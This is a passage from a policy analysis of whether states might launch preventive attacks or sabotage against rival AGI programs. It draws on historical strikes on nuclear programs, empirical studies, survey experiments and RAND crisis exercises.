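For now, disbelief may make preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. This protection could be fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of an attack is 40 percent if leaders are convinced that a rival is about to gain a lasting, decisive advantage, and 1 percent if they are not. If there is a 5 percent chance that leaders will become convinced, the overall chance of an attack is about 3 percent. If that 5 percent rises to 50 percent, the overall chance of an attack rises to about 20 percent, even though the technology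 and the harm a war would do have not changed.

Beliefs about AI capabilities can change quickly. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, though no attack resulted. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks such rapid change weakens the usual reasons for expecting restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and leaders might believe that a point of no return was very close. Brundage calls the resulting danger preemptive war, though most of what he describes is preventive war.

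According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on how states might respond to losing the race to AGI, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially powerful. It could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or close the danger is.

Even specialists disagree about how likely a decisive advantage is. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a state developing superintelligence alone would gain one. He thinks this creates a significant risk of war, because nothing would hold the state to promises it had made beforehand. A commenter who had studied the question for part of a year put the chance below 10 percent, mainly because AI would struggle to defeat nuclear forces reliably.

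Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely a decisive advantage is. Suppose an attack would certainly work and a government fears only domination. If the chance of a decisive advantage is 50 percent, attacking is worthwhile when domination would be more than twice as bad as the harm the government would suffer from attacking. If the chance is 10 percent, domination would have to be more than ten times as bad. Both thresholds double if there is only an even chance that the winner would abuse its position. Delaney himself thinks that a superintelligent power that could guarantee to share its wealth would be very attractive compared with a nuclear war.

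Delaney's two essays are less consistent than they first appear. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he accepts much of the commenter's argument, writing that even superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. His estimate of about 70 percent that China would fear being disempowered rests partly on a forecast that Chinese awareness of AI will grow greatly. So China could come to fear disempowerment even if the commenter were right about the technology.

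Another commenter expected governments to feel much less threatened, because superintelligence would look mostly like a harmless commercial product. Its military uses would appear gradually, more like the spread of computers than the invention of nuclear weapons. Leaders would therefore have no obvious moment to attack. This prediction fits how companies have sold AI so far, but it would fail if a single dramatic demonstration showed a government how far behind it had fallen.

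### Attacks short of war

The case for restraint is much stronger for war than for sabotage. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest attacks to deter, because it is so clear how much the attacker would lose. Smaller attacks may look safer or easier to hide. American and Chinese nuclear forces would discourage large strikes on AI infrastructure, but an attack below some threshold, which neither side knows exactly, would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation. A saboteur who expects to stay hidden has even less reason to fear punishment.

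A government with little to lose by attacking may also try even when it will probably fail. Mueller notes that strong defenses deter attackers only if they have a lot to lose by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on this difference between sabotage and war, and in Root's first game both countries choose sabotage. Burdette and Demelash's finding that *war* is unlikely is consistent with both.

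Sabotage has limits too, because attacks small enough to conceal or deny may achieve less, as Mueller points out. Burdette and Demelash suggest that if AGI depends on very large data centers, states should further reduce the benefit of sabotage by building several of them, spread out and protected, so that no single site is essential. Supporters of MAIM worry that this would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mueller disagrees, because most protective measures give a state little new ability to attack anyone. But these measures are expensive, and private companies may refuse to pay for them. A defense that leaves weak points may also do little, because saboteurs can target them.

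A government that tries sabotage may find that it has gained only a few months. It must then decide whether to stop, repeat the attack or do something more destructive, and by that time the target may be looking for the culprit. Mueller advises against secret attacks on a serious adversary unless the government is confident that they are worthwhile and is ready for exposure or escalation. He warns that a smaller conflict can grow into a small war, and a small war into a big one.

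## Past decisions to attack or spare a rival's weapons program

A government that sabotages a rival's program and gains only a little time has to decide whether to go further. Israel faced that decision over Iraq's nuclear program in 1981 and Iran's in 2025, and bombed both. Other governments planned attacks on nuclear programs but held back. These decisions are the closest precedents for an attack on an AI program. They show what evidence leaders had, how good it was, why they did or didn't act on it, and what followed.

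### China, 1963–64

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy wanted to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. The head of his arms control agency later recalled him thinking aloud that "kind of an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that his officials proposed joint action to the Soviet Union, discussed sabotage with Taiwan and asked the military for a plan for an air attack. The plan needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

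The evidence came mostly from spy planes and satellites. Analysts correctly concluded that China was building a bomb, but they were wrong about how and when. They expected a plutonium bomb, because every earlier nuclear power had started with one, and they concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule. On August 26, 1964, they judged that China would not test a bomb before 1965, but it tested one seven weeks later. Allen Whiting, a China specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, had doubted the official estimate because he thought the Chinese would not put up a test tower unless they were about to use it.

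Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against attacking. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach the United States. An attack might miss undiscovered facilities. It would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On September 15, 1964, weeks before a presidential election, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting the test go ahead unless war broke out for some other reason, and he agreed. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action.

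China tested its first nuclear bomb on October 16, 1964, and the United States came to accept a nuclear-armed China, though some officials had expected a much worse outcome. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a Pentagon report from that month warning that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

American intelligence about China's nuclear program was still poor when the president decided against attacking it. Since 1963, officials' views of what China could do with a bomb had changed more than the intelligence had. Today's skeptics who doubt that AGI would bring military dominance make an argument much like Robert Johnson's.

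### The Soviet threat to China, 1969

Soviet leaders considered a similar attack in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. They knew China could build a bomb, because it had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier, but they were less sure how far it would push the border dispute.

According to CNA, an American research organization, Moscow combined offers to negotiate with increasingly provocative threats, including hints of a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders dismissed the threats at first, but took them seriously after the director of the CIA told reporters on August 27 that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such a strike. They put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time they have done so, and had left Beijing by October, according to the Center for Arms Control and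 Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Border talks reopened that month and the crisis ended, although a settlement took more than a decade.

Historians do not know whether the Soviet Union ever intended to attack China. Burr, quoted in a reader's letter in National Review, leaves open whether a Soviet diplomat's approach to an American official that summer was part of a campaign to intimidate China, a test of American reactions to real plans, or both.

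Of the seven cases, this one most resembles MAIM, because Moscow used the threat of an attack on China's nuclear program to change China's behavior. The threat apparently helped persuade China to negotiate. It also led China to put its small, inexperienced nuclear force on full alert, when a false alarm would have been most dangerous.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel tried sabotage before it bombed an Iraqi reactor. In April 1979, its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse that damaged two reactor cores bound for Iraq. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. The project continued, and on June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of the two French-supplied reactors, known together as Osirak, before it had started operating.

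Israel had good reason to be suspicious. In 1975 Saddam Hussein had publicly called the purchase of the reactors the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. But estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make differed widely. A bomb of the most sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms, which gives the following times:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
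|---|---|---|
| **CIA** | 1 kg | 5 years |
| **Iraqi scientists** | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| **France** | 4 kg | 15 months |
| **Israel** | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Part of the gap may reflect different assumptions about how Iraq would run the reactor. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would struggle to hide it. French technicians worked at the site every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly.

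Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified the attack by saying that if Israel had stood by, "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people." A leader who expects waiting to be that disastrous will attack even if the disaster is unlikely, and Begin also expected the raid to do little harm. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

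Scholars still dispute what the raid achieved. American officials later credited it with preventing Saddam from getting nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, but Reiter disagrees. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool and noticeably more fuel than research did. France would have found out and stopped supplying fuel. Enough plutonium would still not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991, because it had not solved the problems of weapon design.

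Reiter also argues that the raid may have sped up the program. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. By 1990 it had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium), and its chief expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

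Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best one. Tamsett points out that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which Iraqi engineers had still not mastered a decade later. Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is several times higher than most, and that he ignores the inspectors.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and accepts part of each argument. She finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route but also started a covert weapons program where none had existed. She describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former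 Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several others accuse of exaggeration, so Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more reliable on this point.

There is strong evidence that the raid drove Iraq's nuclear work underground. It is harder to tell how much of the program's later growth the raid caused, because Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and had other reasons to want a bomb. Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, so its lack of one does not show that the raid worked.

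### North Korea, 1994

The North Korean crisis began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. North Korea refused further inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. American intelligence analysts thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. They inferred this from incomplete records, but the location of the main reactor, at Yongbyon, was well known.

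The United States came close to attacking North Korea's weapons program. William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it" (quoted in Fuhrmann). The risk was unusually clear because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that if the United States tried a strike like the one on Osirak, "they will be coming south."

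The crisis ended with a deal, the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons material. The freeze lasted about eight years before the deal collapsed, partly over a suspected secret enrichment effort. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Negotiation still delayed North Korea's bomb for longer than Robert Johnson had expected an attack to delay China's.

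### Iraq, 2003

Reiter points out that by 2002, confidence in preventive attacks on weapons programs rested largely on the supposed success at Osirak. Vice President Dick Cheney, who as defense secretary in 1991 had thanked the Osirak pilots, was among those who cited it. President George W. Bush's administration called its new policy "preemption," although Iraq was not about to attack the United States.

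Most American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The evidence was mostly Iraqi purchases of aluminum tubes, reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and testimony from defectors. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and Energy Department experts thought the tubes were for rockets. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived program. The United States invaded later that month.

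The invasion removed Saddam and began years of fighting. American investigators later concluded that Iraq's nuclear program had ended in 1991. They also found that Saddam had avoided proving he had no dangerous weapons because he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. A presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

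Poor intelligence was only part of the reason for the Iraq War. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders were much less willing to tolerate doubt about hostile states, and some had wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. The inspectors' report was the best evidence available in March 2003, but it had little effect because officials who already distrusted Iraq took the lack of findings as a sign of good concealment.

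### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel showed the United States evidence that Syria was building a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. The evidence included photographs from inside the building and was much better than the evidence on Iraq had been. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor. They were less sure that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

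The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the site, but Bush refused. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the air force could easily destroy the target, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification "would create severe blowback." After Iraq, he also wanted his intelligence agencies to say they were sure it was a weapons program. Israel, which had the same evidence, did not have these doubts and destroyed the reactor that September.

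Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the attack. Israel said nothing about it in public for more than ten years, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, deny that anything important had happened and avoid responding. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. This was the most successful of the attacks described here. The program depended on a single site, the reactor was not yet running, and Syria could not replace it without foreign help.

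### Iran, 2025–26

Iran's program was larger, older and better dispersed. Sabotage, including the Stuxnet worm, had slowed it but not stopped it. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent usually used in weapons. Inspectors had measured the stockpile, but Iran's intentions were uncertain. American intelligence agencies had assessed in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel said Iran was close to being able to make several.

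Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three major nuclear sites nine days later. Over the previous year, Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, so retaliation probably looked easier to bear. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early American military assessment put the delay to Iran's program at only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

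The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months after the first strikes. *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, dates the start of this campaign to February 28, 2026, and gives Iran's alleged development of a nuclear program as the reason.

The buildings seem severely damaged. In October the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that he saw no evidence of repairs at the sites hit in either year, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

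Much less is known about the uranium. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had no information about the stockpile, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Grossi told Sputnik in July that he believed it was still at the nuclear sites. The experts in Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further. In November the IAEA said it did not know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

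Iran therefore probably has less ability to enrich uranium than it had in early 2025, but outsiders know much less about what it has left. Before the strikes, inspectors could state the size of its enriched uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. A government now judging whether Iran is secretly making a bomb has worse evidence than the governments that attacked had.

### What separated the attacks from the refusals

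The quality of the evidence does not explain which programs governments attacked. The ability of the target to hit back does rather better:

| | Evidence about the program | Danger of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China, 1964** | Wrong about the type of bomb and the date | Moderate | Left alone |
| **China, 1969** | Certain | High: it had nuclear weapons | Threatened, then talks |
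| **Iraq, 1981** | Disputed | Low | Bombed |
| **North Korea, 1994** | Incomplete | High: Seoul was within range | Negotiated freeze |
| **Iraq, 2003** | Wrong | Low to moderate | Invaded |
| **Syria, 2007** | Good on the reactor, weaker on its purpose | Moderate | Bombed by Israel after the US refused |
| **Iran, 2025–26** | Good on the uranium, disputed on intentions | Moderate and falling | Bombed, then war |

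The ratings for retaliation are rough judgments about how the danger looked at the time, and seven famous cases cannot establish a rule. The cases also offer little support for the idea that better intelligence alone would have prevented the attacks. Syria was building a reactor, and Israel bombed it because good intelligence had revealed it. In Iraq, the invasion went ahead even though the inspectors were right.

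### How often states strike first

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Reiter (1995) looked for interstate wars since 1816 that began as preemption in the strict sense and found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's 1967 war with its Arab neighbors. Reiter suggests that leaders hold back even when they expect an attack because striking first is politically damaging. This supports Fearon's doubt that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself.

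Reiter's finding is reassuring about one danger AI could create, a sudden war in which each side expects the other to strike. It is less reassuring about attacks on weapons programs, which are nearly always preventive. Preemptive and preventive wars together make up about a fifth to a third of major interstate wars, depending on the definitions.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main study of attacks on nuclear programs. It collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. This was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests. In one of the study's models, the coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, nearly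 three times its standard error of 1.006, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. A later team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new cases.

An earlier version of the study, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This seems to contradict the North Korean case. It also seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's later survey, according to which Washington spared China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences of an attack. These findings can be reconciled if fear of a rival's bomb makes leaders consider an attack, and the likely consequences then help determine whether they go through with it. Because the study covers targets without nuclear weapons,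 it cannot show how well the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their earlier findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. They also expected bombing to have disappointing results, since Iran had spread out its facilities and might have secret ones. The attack came thirteen years later, after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024. The forecast was therefore better than it looks, because the open conflict missing in 2012 had since begun, and the warning about hidden sites has held up well. Their approach gives no clear prediction for the United States and China. The two have not fought each other since the Korean War, which makes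 an attack less likely, but China is highly autocratic and their foreign policy interests diverge widely, which makes one more likely.

### Whether attacks delay the bomb

The companion study by Fuhrmann and Kreps covers 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly slowed the target's nuclear program. The wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. In 1991, for example, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but did not attack some plants because the United States did not know they existed.

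The study also finds that the successful attacks came early, well before any nuclear threat was imminent. These attacks were the hardest to justify under international law. A state that waits for convincing evidence before attacking will probably have a stronger legal case but a lower chance of success.

Braut-Hegghammer reaches a related conclusion in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. She suggests that an attack on a country with little nuclear technology may persuade it to give up, while an attack on a country halfway to a bomb has mixed effects. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent, so an attack may hasten its bomb. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support a much stronger claim. If it is right, attacking an American or Chinese AI program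 could backfire, since both countries mastered AI technology long ago.

Scholars count the attacks differently. Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and early 2012, on Iraq and Syria. Braut-Hegghammer counts three "discriminate" attacks, because she adds the Allied raids of 1942–43 on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German program. Fuhrmann's survey, which includes strikes during wars, lists more than a dozen. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* uses a newer dataset covering 1942 to 2023 and finds an overall increase over time, even without the later strikes on Iran.

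### The cases nobody knows about

None of these counts can show how often a frightened government attacks, because decisions not to attack are usually secret and nobody has a full list of them. Historians first documented Kennedy's interest in bombing China in 1988, a quarter of a century later, and one of his closest advisers dismissed it that year as mere talk. The Soviet archives might settle what Moscow intended in 1969.

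Fuhrmann describes about twelve episodes in which a government considered attacking a nuclear program and did not. They include Egyptian plans against Israel in 1967, three Indian plans against Pakistan in the 1980s, and a Soviet proposal to the United States in the 1970s for a joint attack on South Africa. Governments carried out four peacetime campaigns, against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and 2026. On these figures, governments that seriously considered attacking did so roughly a quarter of the time. If records of another twelve decisions not to attack remain hidden in archives, the share falls to roughly one in seven.

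The record probably also omits some attacks, because successful sabotage can look like an accident. It leaves out governments that were worried but never asked for a plan, too. A warning sign about a rival's AI would put a government in the larger group of all worried governments, whether or not they asked for a plan, so the chance of an attack after any one warning sign should be lower than either figure, though the nuclear record cannot show how much lower.

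### Where AI differs from a reactor

Governments own most nuclear weapons programs, while private companies own the leading American AI laboratories. A government threatened from abroad may not be able to make a company stop, at least not quickly. Companies also publish much of their work, so a rival can learn more about them than the CIA could about China's code-named plants. Foreign involvement further complicates an attack. France supplied the Osirak reactor, and a Frenchman died in the raid. A large cloud company serves customers in dozens of countries, possibly including the attacker's own.

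A finished AI model is easier to save from an attack than uranium, because a laboratory can copy it to another site in hours. Iran can only move its 440 kilograms of uranium, which is slow and dangerous. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving and disposing of the material would take weeks if not months, with special machines and protective suits. Bombing a data center would still set an AI program back, because a copied model needs chips to run and far more of them to train its successor. But the program could buy new chips and rebuild the data center. The strikes on Iran also did most of their damage to buildings, and the remaining doubt is about the uranium, which could be moved.

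States have also attacked nuclear facilities with civilian purposes. Osirak was officially a research reactor under international safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. But few people depended on either one. The data centers that train AI models may also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses, so an attack could immediately harm people with no connection to the program. That should make governments more reluctant to bomb them. Fuhrmann notes that a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions specifically restricts attacks on nuclear plants. Data centers are protected only by the general rule against attacking civilian objects.

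The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which is the most important difference between them and the countries whose nuclear programs were bombed in peacetime. Those attacks were meant to keep the targets from getting such weapons. The nearest precedent is therefore the crisis of 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened a nuclear-armed China and then negotiated. An open attack would be even more dangerous today. China's arsenal was small in 1969, and Soviet planners could at least imagine destroying most of it, but neither Washington nor Beijing could now be confident of destroying most of the other's. The record of strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran thus probably exaggerates the chance that either would bomb the other's data centers. It is a better guide to sabotage, which preceded the bombing in Iraq and Iran and which the attacker could hope to carry out without being identified.

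## Survey experiments and crisis exercises

The nuclear cases differed in so many ways that they cannot show which feature of each crisis swayed the leaders. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a crisis. In a survey experiment, they describe an imaginary situation to many people, change one detail for a random half of them, and compare the answers. In a crisis exercise, a small group of officials and specialists plays a government and argues about what to do. Neither method shows how leaders make real decisions, but researchers can use both to directly study crises involving AI.

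### Public support for striking a nuclear program

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks 2013) used survey experiments in Britain and the United States to study why democracies rarely fight each other. Participants read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months, then said whether their own armed forces should attack its nuclear sites. The researchers varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was a military ally, and other features.

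| | Support if the target is not a democracy | Support if it is a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain (762 adults)** | 34% | 21% |
| **United States (1,273 adults)** | 53% | 42% |

Tomz and Weeks found that support for attacking a country developing nuclear weapons was 13 points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States when the country was described as a democracy. This was mainly because people saw a democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as less moral. Their expectations about the cost of an attack, or its chance of failing, explained little of the difference. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a rival's apparent intentions matter as well as its power.

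It is less clear what people were reacting to. In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) reanalyzed the Tomz and Weeks data and attributed the preference for democracies to ethnocentrism and race. Someone who reads "democracy" may picture a country like their own. Rathbun and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which Americans and Britons were readier to use force against an Islamic country than a Christian one. If they are right, changing one word in the description of a country changed several of the participants' beliefs about it.

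The result may not hold in China either. In a similar experiment there, people did not distinguish between democracies and other countries once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the use of force.

The higher American figure, 53 percent, suggests that a preventive strike is not unthinkable to the American public when the target looks hostile and cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. It applies less well to an attack on a Chinese AI program, because the country in the survey did not yet have a bomb, while China, though also not a democracy, could retaliate with hundreds.

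Public opinion probably has some influence on leaders. Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo later found in experiments that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favored it. This influence should be strongest for an open attack, because a government that sabotages a program in secret does not need voters' approval, at least until the sabotage is discovered.

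### Replacing the bomb with an AI program

There seems to be no published experiment in which a representative sample was asked about attacking a rival's AI program. The closest large survey, which Gallup conducted with 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, was about building weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons for the United States. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support roughly doubled to 25 percent. People who feel threatened by a rival's AI may therefore want to match it, as Americans did when they overestimated Soviet missile forces. The survey did not measure how many would want to attack it.

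*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, describes a small pilot that did ask about an attack. The participants were 42 members of the forum's Telegram channel, and about half of them imagined being president of the United States. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China would give it control of the Chinese military within days or weeks. China was hiding this, and no further reliable intelligence would arrive in time. The advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with "all available capabilities." Of those who read this scenario, 38 percent authorized the strike.

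If 21 people read the scenario, 38 percent is eight people, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 21 to 59 percent. The members of a LessWrong channel have also probably thought about runaway AI much more than most people.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The scenario removes nearly every reason to wait, since the threat is close, no more evidence will come, and no adviser disagrees. It also omits China's nuclear weapons. Most readers still rejected the strike, which is perhaps more notable given this wording. But everyone who was asked about the strike read the same text, so the pilot cannot show whether they would have answered differently if one adviser had objected.

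The experiment's main purpose was to test whether imagining such a crisis changes people's expectations of cooperation. Those who had read the scenario put the chance that the two countries would ever allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centers at 28 percent, against 23 percent for the others. Their estimates for three other forms of cooperation were also higher. The combined result had a *p*-value of 0.040, so a difference at least this large would appear in about one in 25 such tests if the scenario had no effect. This is weak evidence that talking about an attack need not make people fatalistic.

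A proper experiment would not be hard to run. With about 320 people for each version of the text, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the American one in Tomz and Weeks. The most useful versions would differ in whether the rival can retaliate, whether the evidence concerns its capability or its plans, and whether the proposed attack is a bombing or covert sabotage. The type of attack could matter more to respondents than its military effect. In experiments on weapons, people have often preferred an operation that used weapons they found acceptable to one that was more effective or less deadly but used weapons they disliked.

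### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

The largest set of exercises on advanced AI comes from RAND. Players simulate the committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the US president on national security. They receive news of a crisis, discuss courses of action prepared by their staff, and recommend one to the president. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play summed across players. Each run lasts two hours, so the average group had about 13 players. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The players are closer to real decision-makers than survey respondents are. For example, in *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a pandemic scenario ten times with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

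*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report from the series, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins when American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

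The players often proposed building up AI capacity by investing in American AI companies, relaxing energy regulations, and finding ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about how far to go, and Predd and colleagues trace the disagreement to two beliefs.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

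Burdette and Demelash's analysis would predict this pattern, which comes from people arguing about a specific crisis. It does not prove that believing in a lasting advantage caused the aggressive advice. The players brought their beliefs with them, and a person who already distrusts China may be quicker both to believe in the advantage and to recommend acting against it. RAND could test this by telling half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would soon disappear.

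The players also had to judge whether a 12-month timetable was believable and whether the company had really built AGI. Their view of how much time was left depended on how they defined AGI. The intelligence failures over China and Iraq involved physical objects that analysts could at least define. In this case, officials could have good access to a program and still disagree about whether it had produced AGI.

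RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario comes closer to an attack. Players acting for the United States learn that China has gained an advantage in AI for cyber operations. According to summaries of the exercise, they favored an aggressive response, including acquiring China's model or disrupting it. Only disrupting the model would count as escalation, but a president who approved stealing the model might later face pressure to do damage while American operators still had access.

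The result is plausible because the players faced a capability that could be used against them immediately, and the responses they favored fall well short of war. It also fits the view that nuclear weapons deter bombing much more than they deter sabotage.

### Games with more than one side

Two Moonshots scripts China's part in advance, so nothing the players do can frighten the Chinese government. RAND's Breakwater game, from April 2026, addresses what pushes American and Chinese players toward a preventive cyberattack. With players on both sides, one team can interpret the other's precautions as warning signs, which is how Schelling's spiral, in which each side lowers its standard of proof, would start.

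Intelligence Rising, an older game, usually has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports the game developers' finding that governments sometimes use military action when they believe they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." The developers drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. The facilitators also noticed that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Similarly, in the exercises MIRI described, teams sabotaged each other's projects but never ended them.

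The attackers in Intelligence Rising were the governments that were behind, whereas Burdette and Demelash expect the state that already has AGI to be the more likely attacker. The game is not strong evidence against them. The attacks are reported only as happening "sometimes", with no count, and the finding rests on what facilitators remembered and thought worth mentioning. Players who are losing also have little reason to hold back near the end of a game, while a government that comes second in AI would still have to govern afterward.

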